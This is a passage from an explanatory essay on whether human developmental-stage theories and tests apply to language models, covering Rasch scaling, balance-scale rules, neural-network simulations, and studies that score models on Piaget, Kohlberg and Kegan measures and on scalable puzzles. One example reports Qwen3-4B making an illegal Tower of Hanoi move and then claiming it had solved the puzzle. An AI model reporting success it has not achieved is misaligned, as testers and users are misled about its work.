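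This is weaker evidence of breaks between orders. Someone with an even chance on the hardest question of one order would have a modestly lower chance, about 34%, on the easiest question of the next. A gap between orders can also easily exceed the distance between neighbouring questions, because that distance shrinks as researchers write more questions for each order. Each row of the published map of difficulties covers about a quarter of a logit. A single empty row separates the primary questions from the concrete ones, and another separates the formal questions from the systematic ones, but there is also an empty row within the primary order and two within the systematic order. Only the gaps on either side of the abstract order, three rows each, are clearly wider than those inside an order.

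The study's tests covered only the questions, but the map also shows where the participants are. They appear at almost every height, and the four longest rows of participants are in the four gaps between orders. The Rasch model puts people there when they get nearly everything right up to one order and nearly everything wrong above it. This pattern is better evidence for stages than the gaps themselves, though it would also appear if the questions within each order were near copies of one another.

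Commons and colleagues also claimed that the orders are equally spaced. The average difficulties on the map lie roughly 1.4 to 1.6 logits apart, and none of the study's tests rejected equal spacing. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the spacing is equal. To see how much irregularity they could detect, they randomly shifted the number assigned to each order up or down. The fit became significantly worse only when the shifts reached between a quarter and a third of an order, so moderately unequal spacing remains possible. The abstract nevertheless describes the result as apparent "empirical and mathematical confirmation". Equal spacing also wouldn't show that there are breaks between the orders, because a continuous scale can have evenly spaced marks, as a ruler does.

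### Can the questions create the gap?

A test writer can create a gap in difficulty by leaving questions out. Twenty problems like 4 + 3 and twenty like 347 × 86 will form two groups on any Rasch scale, and adding problems like 28 + 15 and 23 × 4 will fill the gap. Commons and colleagues wrote only one or two kinds of problem for each order, and the kinds differed in more than their order. Abstract problems had two variables across three earlier washes, while formal problems had four variables across six. A problem with three variables would probably have been between them in difficulty.

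The number of variables can't fully explain how hard the problems were, because the abstract problems were harder than the concrete ones despite having two ingredients instead of four. The theory also allows questions between the orders. Commons and colleagues describe "subtask" actions, which combine a single action of one order with actions of lower orders, and suggest that development may take place within the gaps. Their test had no items for these, so the empty space on the scale may partly reflect which items they chose to write.

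The gaps could also be wider because participants worked from easy problems to hard ones and the researchers scored blank answers as wrong. If some people gave up when they reached an unfamiliar kind of problem, all the later problems would appear harder than they were. Presenting the problems in random order and counting blanks separately would remove this concern. The easy problems may also have taught participants how to approach the harder ones, which Commons and colleagues regarded as a benefit.

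### Interviews and a reading test

Interviews avoid the problem of written questions because people produce their own arguments. In *Meaning and the Hierarchical Complexity of Language (Education as play)*, Dawson (1998) reported on 153 interviews that opened with the question "What is a good education?" She divided each interview into 2 to 15 arguments, and a rater who didn't know whose they were scored them using Commons's system. A typical idea at the concrete order is that pupils should have fun at school. At the abstract order, the speaker combines fun with learning and says that learning should be fun. In her analysis, which used a relative of the Rasch model, people either made all their arguments at one stage or mixed two adjacent stages. The estimates for both stages and people formed a "sharply step-like pattern" with large gaps. Her *Curriculum Vitae* from Lectica lists a 2004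 monograph, *"A good education is…"*, which is probably the published account of the larger study.

Dawson-Tunick, Commons and colleagues later studied the same question using moral reasoning in *The shape of development*. According to Pollock's notes in *The Shape of Development*, they pooled about 750 samples from several studies and found good evidence for both stages and plateaus. Plateaus are long periods at one level, separated by shorter periods of moving back and forth between levels.

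The scoring could produce much of this pattern by itself, because raters give whole numbers. Suppose people's true levels are spread evenly from 10 to 11, and each person's arguments vary by up to a tenth of an order in either direction. A rater who rounds every argument to the nearest order will give only 10s to everyone below 10.4 and only 11s to everyone above 10.6. Four-fifths of the people will appear settled at one stage, even though their true levels don't cluster. Dawson's result does show that people are consistent when they talk about one topic, since wide variation would have scattered their scores over several orders. Her sample therefore shows little décalage within education, but it can't show whether the same people would reason at the same level about money or physics.

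Theoretical levels do not always predict difficulty. Daftarifard and Lange (2009), in *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests*, used two forms of an English reading test, each taken by more than 200 students in Iran. They sorted the questions into five ascending theoretical levels: perception, speed reading, word-based reading, analysis and interpretation. The rank correlation between theoretical level and observed difficulty, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.22 on one form and 0.23 on the other. Interpretation questions were easier on average than analysis questions (-0.1 versus 0.8 logits). Two questions about the same skill, interpreting the words that link sentences, differed in difficulty by more than three logits.

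The reading questions still fitted the Rasch model well, so a test can form a good single scale even when the theory of its levels is wrong. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the levels. The comparison with the laundry study is somewhat unfair to reading theories, because nobody built the interpretation questions out of the analysis questions, whereas each order of laundry problem contains the one below. So Brainerd's point about measurement sequences applies to the laundry problems. An editor's note to the article adds that the Lexile system, which rates texts by features such as word frequency and sentence length, predicts the difficulty of reading questions very well.

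### Rules and strategies on the balance scale

Siegler's four rules for the balance beam, or balance scale, make more specific predictions than a score does. Rule I uses only weight, Rule II adds distance when the weights are equal, Rule III considers both but guesses among the three possible outcomes when they conflict, and Rule IV multiplies weight by distance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts.

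| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the weights differ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the distances differ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more distance falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, scale balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

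On conflict problems where the heavier side falls, a child who uses Rule I will do better than an older child who uses Rule III. A single scale of ability can't produce this reversal. The pattern of right and wrong answers is therefore stronger evidence of different ways of reasoning than any total score.

Children apply the rules less consistently than the table suggests. In 1986 Ferretti and Butterfield found that children gave answers typical of a more advanced rule when the two sides differed greatly in torque, the product of weight and distance. Jansen and van der Maas later found this effect only when the difference was extreme. The effect is décalage within a single task. Fischer and his colleagues argued that spurts in ability appear only when children are tested under the conditions in which they perform best, so a child tested without support may seem to improve gradually.

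Siegler later moved away from the idea that a child has one rule at a time, arguing that children know several strategies at once and that development consists mostly of changes in how often they use each one. Suppose a child solves twenty sums by counting everything on her fingers 14 times, counting up from the larger number 5 times and remembering the answer once. Half a year later, the figures are 6, 9 and 5, and after a year they are 1, 5 and 14. The strategies differ in kind, but the change is gradual. A researcher who labels the child by her most frequent strategy will see three stages, with a sudden change whenever one strategy overtakes another.

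Brainerd argued that stages, even sharp ones, describe behaviour but don't explain it. Suppose we say that a child thinks the longer row has more coins because she is preoperational. If we know she is preoperational from answers like this one, the explanation is circular. To explain her answers, researchers would need to name a cause they can measure separately, and show that changing the cause changes the answers. The same applies to saying that a language model fails a puzzle because it hasn't reached the formal stage. Van der Maas and Molenaar's approach partly meets this objection because it requires a separate cause, such as memory capacity, but they could only suggest what that cause might be.

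### A network that learned gradually

Researchers can examine the cause directly in a neural network. McClelland's network took in the weight and distance on each side of the scale and learned to predict which side would fall. Training changed every connection slightly after each set of examples. McClelland included more problems with equal distances because he assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance. He gave the network no rules, but for long periods its answers fitted one of Siegler's rules.

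A simplified example shows how small changes can do this. Suppose that information about distance passes through two connections in sequence, and that its effect on the answer is the product of their strengths. Both strengths start at 0.05, and at each training step each connection gains a tenth of the other's strength. The effect of distance is 0.0025 at the start, 0.017 after 10 steps, 0.11 after 20 and 0.76 after 30. If distance changes the answer only when its effect passes 0.5, it will make no difference to the answer for 27 steps and then change it at the 28th, even though both connections grow by 10% at every step.

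Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and applied tests from catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions, and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the evidence that the same kind of analysis finds in children. They judged from a further simulation that the networks learned links between stimuli and responses rather than rules. But Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, later presented a network that moves from Rule I to Rule II and shows the signs predicted by catastrophe theory that Jansen and van der Maas had found in children.

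If Schapiro and McClelland are right, even several signs occurring together don't show that a learner has acquired a new kind of mechanism. Van der Maas and Molenaar could reply that catastrophe theory always allowed smooth causes, and that by a transition they meant only a jump in behaviour. The dispute is then partly about whether a stage is a fact about behaviour or about the mechanism behind it. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to that mechanism. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, report that their networks, which grow in discrete steps, fit human data better than earlier models. But McClelland's network also went through rule-like phases, though its structure stayed the same.

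### What the tests would need from AI systems

To look for two clusters, researchers would need many systems, including mediocre ones, because the leading models may all be at the same stage. With few systems, a gap between clusters could appear by chance. If each system's score were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the middle third would be empty about 13% of the time with five systems and less than 2% of the time with ten. These figures assume that the systems are independent, but many language models are variants of one another, and ten versions of the same model are closer to one observation than to ten.

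Researchers would also need each system's answer to every question, because a crossover like the one between Rule I and Rule III doesn't show up in total scores. They would need several unrelated kinds of question for each order, written by people who don't know the theory's predictions, and questions designed to fall between orders. Each question should start a new conversation, so that easy problems don't prepare the system for hard ones. Testing the same systems in several subjects would show whether they cross a threshold in every subject at about the same level of ability or show décalage as often as people do.

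Some tests would be easier to run on AI models than on children. Researchers can test the same model hundreds of times without it remembering earlier attempts, and they can change one possible cause while holding the others constant. For example, they could let a model write 100, 200 or 300 words before answering and see whether its success rate rises evenly or jumps. To find sudden jumps in learning, they would need copies of a model saved at close intervals during training.

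Raising and lowering a model's word limit is a poor test for hysteresis. If the model starts each question afresh, nothing carries over, so its results will be the same in both directions. Within a single conversation it may lag behind the change, but only because it copies its own previous answer. Training has a lasting effect on a network's connections, so a better test would gradually increase the share of training examples that teach a skill and then reduce it again. If the skill appeared when the share reached 10% and disappeared only when it fell to 3%, and the difference wasn't just due to slow forgetting, that would be the kind of hysteresis van der Maas and Molenaar had in mind.

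## Human developmental tests given to language models

A quicker way to look for stages in AI systems is to give them tests that psychologists designed for people, or new questions in the same style. The result is a stage or an age that is easy to compare with a child's or an adult's. Researchers have used tests based on Piaget's theory and on two theories that extend stages into adulthood, Lawrence Kohlberg's on moral reasoning and Robert Kegan's on how people make sense of their experience.

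### A cognitive age for GPT-4

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's theory. It leaves out reflexes and sensorimotor skills because most language models handled only text at the time. The question writers were adults with backgrounds in psychology or AI who had to pass an exam on the theory. A question for the sensorimotor stage asks whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth. One for the concrete operational stage asks what happens to the total mass of a stone when someone cuts it in two. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, but the study still shows clearly what is needed to convert a model's answers into an equivalent human age.

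The researchers also gave 207 people aged 6 to 20 questionnaires with ten questions for each ability. They discarded those completed in less than ten minutes, which left 141. Scores rose with age, with a correlation of 0.74. But even the youngest participants were years past the sensorimotor stage, so these results can't show whether the question about the covered ball measures what infants learn.

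The questions had between two and five options, so the researchers corrected the scores for guessing. A correct answer counts as 1, and a wrong answer to a question with k options counts as -1/(k - 1). With four options, a wrong answer subtracts a third of a point. Someone who guesses on 100 such questions will get about 25 right and lose about 25 points for the 75 wrong answers, for a score of about zero. GPT-4 scored 59.4% on planning, which corresponds to 146 correct answers out of 210, because the 64 wrong ones subtract 21.3 points and leave 124.7. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 6.7%, which corresponds to 63 correct answers, compared with about 52 from guessing.

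They then fitted a formula that predicts a person's age from the average corrected scores A1 to A4 at Piaget's four stages:

age = b + w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + w3 × A3 + w4 × A4

Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to 80% of the questionnaires, which gave a ratio of 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. On the remaining questionnaires, from about 28 people, the rank correlation between predicted and real age was 0.94. The formula gave GPT-4 an age of 20.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo an age of 16.1.

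The published scores and ages imply that a score of zero corresponds to a cognitive age of about 3.7 and a perfect score to about 23. A program that guesses at random therefore has a cognitive age of nearly four, and a 60-year-old who answers everything correctly has a cognitive age of 23. GPT-4's age of 20 means that its weighted average was somewhat below that of the adults, whose scores gave 21.5. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 answers questions the way a 20-year-old does, as the scores for each ability show. OPT 6.7B, in the table, is a small model from 2022.

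| Piaget's stage | Ability | OPT 6.7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Constancy of objects | -4.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Sensorimotor | Early representation | 64.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Preoperational | Use of symbols | 41.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Preoperational | Empathy | -3.0 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Concrete operational | Conservation | 13.5 | 65.9 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
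| Concrete operational | Induction | 10.6 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 91.6 |
| Concrete operational | Reversibility | 20.1 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 92.0 |
| Formal operational | Reasoning from assumptions | -0.8 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Formal operational | Relations between statements | -0.5 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| Formal operational | Planning | 14.2 | 6.7 | 59.4 | 95.6 |

GPT-4 scored 99.4% on reasoning from assumptions and 59.4% on planning, both abilities from the formal operational stage. Its stage depends on the scoring rule. If one success is enough, GPT-4 is formal operational. If a stage requires 95% on every ability, as in Commons and Richards's standard for consolidation, GPT-4 has consolidated only the sensorimotor stage. The same is true of the adults, who scored 84.2% on empathy. The age formula averages the scores, which hides this unevenness. A perfect planning score would have raised GPT-4's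 calculated age by less than a year.

GPT-4 also did better on reasoning from assumptions, which belongs to a later stage, than on any of the concrete operational abilities that stage is supposed to include. Either GPT-4 acquired its abilities in a different order from children, or the questions don't measure what their labels suggest. The published example supports the second explanation. Given that Anna is angry, that the angry one is a swan and that the swan likes cats, the model has to answer what Anna likes. This takes three look-ups among stated facts and no hypothesis. If most of the 250 questions on this ability follow the same pattern, a model that can solve one can solve nearly all of them, which would explain the rise from 27.5% to 99.4% without a new stage.

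GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on nine of the ten abilities and equally well on the other. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on none, this looks like a difference in degree. But the gains ranged from 0 to 72 percentage points, so a single number would be a crude summary of the difference.

Wang and colleagues also found that larger models scored higher, and that models trained for conversation scored higher than versions trained only to continue text. At 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), conversation training added three to four years to the cognitive age of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. But the chat models wrote their answers, while for the text models the researchers took whichever option the model made most probable. The method can change scores a lot. When they had the small model GPT-2 pick a lettered option instead, its score on early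 representation fell from 41.3% to -6.7%. At 70 billion parameters, the two versions of Llama-2 have identical scores on all ten abilities in the paper's table, although the researchers write that the chat version did far better. The identical scores are almost certainly a copying error.

To find out whether later abilities depend on earlier ones, the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo that it lacked a particular ability and then tested the others. Its scores on advanced abilities fell, and they concluded that the abilities depend on one another much as they do in humans. However, the instruction for removing constancy told the model to imagine itself as a child under two, and a model playing a toddler will do badly on most things. Models readily imitate children. *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports on an experiment in which language models simulated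 child-like language and understanding. The drop in scores shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo could follow the instruction, but it is weak evidence of how the model's abilities depend on one another.

### Moral dilemmas and Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg gave people stories such as the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. He scored the reasons people gave, whichever choice they made. At stages 1 and 2, people reason from punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and to rules. At stages 5 and 6, called post-conventional, they appeal to abstract principles such as human rights.

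Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 language models the Heinz dilemma and five others, about a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The models answered three times in each of three conditions: directly, after reasoning step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage.

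The judge placed 86% of the responses at stage 5 or 6 and 10% at stage 4. The researchers' reference distribution for people has about 20% at stages 5 and 6 and half at stage 4. Every model averaged between stage 5.0 and 6.0, even one with only 8 billion parameters. Larger models scored slightly higher, but size explained only about 5% of the variation, and the instructions made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They argue that alignment training, which uses ratings of a model's answers to make them more acceptable, has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without developing the reasoning itself.

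As further support, the researchers report that each model's stage hardly changed between dilemmas, and that the average for all models ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. They say that a system which gives identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about them. But only the stage was nearly identical, and the models' choices depended heavily on the dilemma. Nearly all of them broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's. Strict stage theories also predict that a person will reason at the same stage about different problems, so scattered results would have been evidence against the models having a stage.

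The other result is that a few models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers classed as stage 3 or 4, although reasons and choices were clearly associated for most models. The gaps were largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B and smallest for the largest reasoning models. Kohlberg scored reasons rather than choices because people can defend either choice at any stage, so the mismatch is not strong evidence that the stated reasons don't guide the choices. Some of it may come from how the researchers classified the choices. One of the study's charts labels rule-breaking as the principled action, but a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to decide is both following a rule and acting on principle.

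Using language models as judges also weakens the conclusion. Alignment training rewards appeals to rights and dignity, and the judges had the same kind of training, so they may favor those appeals too. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the goals of alignment training by definition. They compared three judges, whose average ratings were 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47. The judges could still have disagreed about individual responses, and no human rated a sample for comparison.

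If alignment training explains the results, the type of training should matter, but Kasat and colleagues found no significant difference between general, coding and reasoning models (p = 0.065). All 13 models had probably received some alignment training, so the study has no comparison model trained only to predict text. The closest is Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that, according to Kasat and colleagues, received less moral training and scored lower. It did use fewer moral words, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) used a better design to study a different ability, reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions. It compared 73 children aged 7 to 10 with 11 models, including base models, which have had no alignment training.

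Some of the study's figures also seem to conflict. The researchers measure the distance between each model's stages and the human distribution on a scale where 0 means identical. One chart gives a range of 0.20 to 0.76, but another puts every model above 0.60. The main table puts 10% of responses at stage 4, but a chart in the appendix shows stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of the total. The broad finding that most responses fell at stages 5 and 6 holds either way, but how much the models differ from people is uncertain.

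A large difference from the human distribution wouldn't show much. Kasat and colleagues expected a model with real moral reasoning to move towards that distribution, where stage 4 is the most common. But a panel of moral philosophers would also be far from it, and nobody would conclude that they were only imitating moral reasoning. The human figures are also doubtful. The paper attributes them partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The experiment recorded their choices, not their reasons, so it can't show what stage they were reasoning at.

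### Completing sentences

Kegan's theory describes what people can step back from and examine. At stage 2, people see situations in terms of their own needs. At stage 3, other people's expectations shape how they see themselves. At stage 4, they judge those expectations by their own values, and at stage 5 they can examine several value systems, including their own. Stages 3 and 4 are the most common among adults. The standard assessment is a 60- to 90-minute interview scored by a certified rater.

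*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) replaced the interview with 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "When both choices feel right...". In the study, 83 people from 19 countries completed the sentences, and three raters with a basic knowledge of the theory rated each person's answers. The raters' agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were unanimous about 23 people, split two to one about 52, and gave three different ratings to the other 8. Language models gave the same rating as the human raters for 46% of participants and came within half a stage for 83%.

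The researchers then gave the sentences to 29 language models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, as the only rater. The ratings rose with release date. The most capable models averaged 3.97 and the smaller, faster ones 3.55. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated highest, at stage 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at stage 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating was attributed to its single-word answers, such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate". But the instructions allowed single-word answers and told respondents to write the first thing that came to mind. At least part of the upward trend may therefore come from newer models writing longer and more reflective answers.

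Xiao and colleagues use "stage" to describe how a response is organised, not a lasting trait of whoever wrote it, so they don't claim that the models are at these stages. They use the ratings only to compare texts that models produced under the same conditions. This caution is justified, because the source of the text affects the rating even when the person stays the same. In a follow-up, 69 participants had their usual chatbot estimate their stage from past conversations. The chatbots' estimates averaged 4.15, while human raters who read the same people's completed sentences gave an average of 3.67. The two methods matched exactly for only about a quarter of participants, and their agreement was almost no better than chance.

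### The same problems in pictures and in words

*Species of Mind* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2025) gave ChatGPT 5.0, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4.0 and DeepSeek tests that developmental psychologists had already given to schoolchildren and students. The main test has 85 items at five levels, from completing 8 + a = 11 to recognising that one counterexample can refute a theory that many observations support. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and so is *Profiles of Mind* (July 2026), which appears to be a reworked version of the same study.

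ChatGPT got 90.4% of the main test right, Gemini 87.9%, Grok 78.0% and DeepSeek 66.1%. The average was 45.9% for 15-year-olds, 56.5% for 18-year-olds and 69.6% for university students. The models' scores fell from the easier levels to the harder ones, as people's did. A single scale of difficulty would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the levels are stages.

The models did much worse with pictures. In one task, the solver has to work out which shape belongs in a marked cell of a partly filled 4 × 4 grid, where every row and column must contain a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross. Eight-year-olds do this almost perfectly. When the researchers uploaded the puzzles as a document, ChatGPT and Grok did very badly, and Gemini and DeepSeek treated them as unsolvable. With screenshots, ChatGPT and Gemini solved every puzzle, while Grok remained below the eight-year-olds.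 DeepSeek needed a written description of each cell's contents. The university students also beat the models on the main test's visual and spatial problems.

The grid puzzle requires the same reasoning in every format, so the failures with the uploaded document were failures to read the puzzle, and a stage assigned from that version would have been wrong. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones, so the weakness with pictures may have shrunk. But the measurement problem would remain even if that weakness had disappeared, because tests built for people are designed for test-takers who can see the page, and a model's low score may only show that it can't.

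Other failures depended on the models' assumptions about the test. One type of problem interleaves two number series, as in 9, 9, 12, 6, 18, 3. The first, third and fifth numbers grow by factors of 4/3 and 3/2, so the next factor is 2 and the seventh number is 36. Three of the four models failed such problems because they tried to fit a single rule to the whole sequence, but succeeded once the researchers told them that their answer was wrong. Three also failed on logical fallacies, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and their explanations afterwards cited reluctance to choose that option. Needing such a hint might mean that a child is in transition between two levels, whereas a model may only have misjudged what kind of answer was expected.

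Demetriou and colleagues also argue that the abilities of models and people have a similar structure, with one general factor behind the separate skills. Four models are too few to test this, so the researchers generated 300 artificial cases from the four models' scores, adding a common factor to keep the links between skills that they had seen in the real models. The general factor they later found in the artificial data therefore came partly from the one they had added.

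### Whether human stages can apply to a machine

These studies have prompted several objections to using human stages for AI systems. One is that a language model doesn't go through childhood. In stage theories, later abilities build on what infants learn through movement and the senses. Demetriou and colleagues accept that the models reached the upper levels without the lower ones. *CogDevelop2K* (2024), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes their cognitive development as "reversed". If a higher stage has to include the lower one, as Piaget held, a system that lacks the lower stage can't be at the higher one, however well it does on the test.

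A model does have a history, which is its training. *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) proposes checking whether a model's gains during training follow the order in which children acquire the same abilities. This would test for a fixed order much better than comparing finished models of different sizes, because a 70-billion-parameter model did not develop from a 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues name the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of their own study. Even a match with children might not indicate stages, because simple ideas are more common in text and easier to learn, and a model might acquire them first for that reason. Brainerd's objection would also apply wherever the later task contains the earlier one.

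The models' training data also includes the theories and the tests. The coin problem and the Heinz dilemma appear in many textbooks, along with the expected answers for each stage. New questions partly solve this, and CogLM's were new in 2024, but they were published online, where later models could train on them. Benchmarks of every kind have this problem. For Piaget's problems, a simple remedy is to change the situation so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. If the adult spreads out one row of coins and also adds a coin to it, a model that has only learned to say "the same number" will fail.

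New questions don't help when the model knows the scoring system. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write answers in the role of 23 characters from the literature on adult development, each with an assigned stage or transition between stages. Three models, including Gemini, then identified the intended stage in all 138 sets of answers, while human raters identified it in only 65% of the 46 sets they read. This suggests that models know Kegan's theory well enough to produce text at a chosen stage and recognise the stage in one another's writing. A person who had studied the theory could do the same in an interview, but few people have studied it, and any large language model has probably read a good deal about it. This objection applies to Kegan's and Kohlberg's tests but is much weaker for puzzles with a correct answer, because knowing that a puzzle belongs to the formal stage doesn't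 help to solve it.

Another objection is that raters reward an answer's wording instead of the structure of its reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's single words and the models' talk of rights and dignity both support this objection. In one analysis by Kasat and colleagues, models whose responses were less dense in meaning rarely reached stage 6, while those above a threshold reached it more than 40% of the time. But another analysis in the same study found that no single feature of the writing reliably predicted the stage. Defenders of stage scoring can answer that trained raters look for structure, and that Commons's system defines it separately from vocabulary. Researchers could test this by rewriting each answer in plainer and in grander words without changing the argument. If the ratings stayed the same, the raters would be responding to structure.

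A stricter check would compare a model's reasons with its behaviour. Kasat and colleagues suggest dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action. One could also ask a model for its reasons in one case and then change a detail that those reasons make important. Suppose a model's answer is that Heinz may steal the drug because a life outweighs property. If the drug would only relieve a mild headache, that principle no longer supports the theft, so the answer should change. If only the colour of the packaging changes, the answer should stay the same. This test shows whether the stated reasons affect the model's answers, which can't be learned from rating the text alone.

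The fourth objection is that human age norms have no meaning for a machine. A cognitive age of 12 predicts roughly what else a child can do, because children's abilities tend to grow together. GPT-3.5 Turbo's age of 16.1 predicts almost nothing about its other abilities, since it planned barely better than chance but matched adults on questions about symbols and empathy. Defenders of age scores can fairly reply that human performance is still a useful measure of difficulty. A question can be ranked by the ages at which children usually pass or fail it, and METR similarly measures tasks by the time they take a skilled person. But this supports attaching ages to the questions, not to the models. The human distribution of Kohlberg's stages has the same limitation, because it describes what is common among people, and there is no reason to expect a model to be typical.

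The remaining objection is that a model's abilities within a stage are too uneven for it to have a stage. GPT-4's scores on formal operational abilities differed by 40 points, and the adults' by 18. But people show the same unevenness, which is called décalage. The comparison with adults also exaggerates the contrast, because people who score near 100% have little room to vary. Teenagers with GPT-4's overall score would be a fairer comparison. Xiao and colleagues found that the answers Gemini wrote for invented characters were more uniform than real people's. A stage 4 character sounded like stage 4 in nearly every sentence, while the signs of a real person's stage were spread unevenly across the questions.

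Uneven performance alone is therefore not a reason to reject stages for machines. It counts against them when a model's stage no longer predicts how it does on other tasks, which researchers can test directly. If models that pass one formal operational task are more likely to pass an unrelated one, after controlling for general ability, the stage predicts something that a single scale of ability does not. CogLM's scores could hardly settle this, because they cover only three formal abilities and a dozen models, several of them versions of the same model.

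## Puzzles whose difficulty can be raised step by step

A rule-based puzzle avoids two of the problems with human tests. Nobody has to rate a model's prose, because a program can check the answer, or decide what age the answer corresponds to. The researcher can also make the puzzle longer without changing its rules, then watch where a system starts to fail and what kind of mistake it makes first.

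### How to build an adjustable puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver must move the n - 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then bring the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

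M(n) = 2 × M(n - 1) + 1

Adding disks makes the Tower of Hanoi harder without changing its rules. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n - 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, seven need 127, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million.

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi adds steps, but it doesn't clearly raise the order of hierarchical complexity. A solver can tell which disk to move by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. With ten disks, a solver who follows this rule repeats the same small task 1,023 times. Discovering the plan requires treating "move the smaller stack" as a single action inside a larger one, which is closer to what Commons meant by coordination.

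The checking program tracks every disk, carries out the proposed moves in order and stops at the first illegal one. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had to move seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on a peg that held disk 3. It continued to move 63 and reported that all the disks were on the last peg. A tester who read only the last line might have accepted this, although a seven-disk solution takes at least 127 moves.

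A program can also generate new puzzles, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to answer from memory, because it has only one standard puzzle for each number of disks and its solution is a common programming exercise. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, dealt with this by numbering the disks in random order instead of by size, so that a memorised list of moves is useless but the method still works.

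### How small errors add up to a collapse

Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

S(n) = p^(2^n - 1)

The table shows this for a model that makes one error in a thousand moves and another that makes one in ten thousand.

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
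|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

If a model's error rate per move is e, its chance of success falls to one half when the puzzle takes about 0.69/e moves. That is 693 moves for the first model, between nine and ten disks, and 6,931 for the second, between twelve and thirteen. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so halving the error rate lets a model solve a puzzle with one more disk at the same chance of success, and dividing the error rate by ten adds about 3.3 disks.

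Each model's success rate seems to drop abruptly as disks are added, and with 12 disks one model fails almost every time while the other usually succeeds. But by construction, the models differ only in how often they make mistakes, which is a difference of degree.

Much of the steepness of the decline in accuracy comes from how quickly a puzzle's solution lengthens as pieces are added. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the solver has to swap the two sides. This takes (n + 1)^2 - 1 moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 89% of the time with 10 checkers of each colour and 2% of the time with 63. In the Tower of Hanoi, adding only five disks can produce a similar decline. Plotted against the number of moves, the two accuracy curves would be identical. All-or-nothing scoring can also create apparent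 jumps between models of different sizes.

### Apple's experiment

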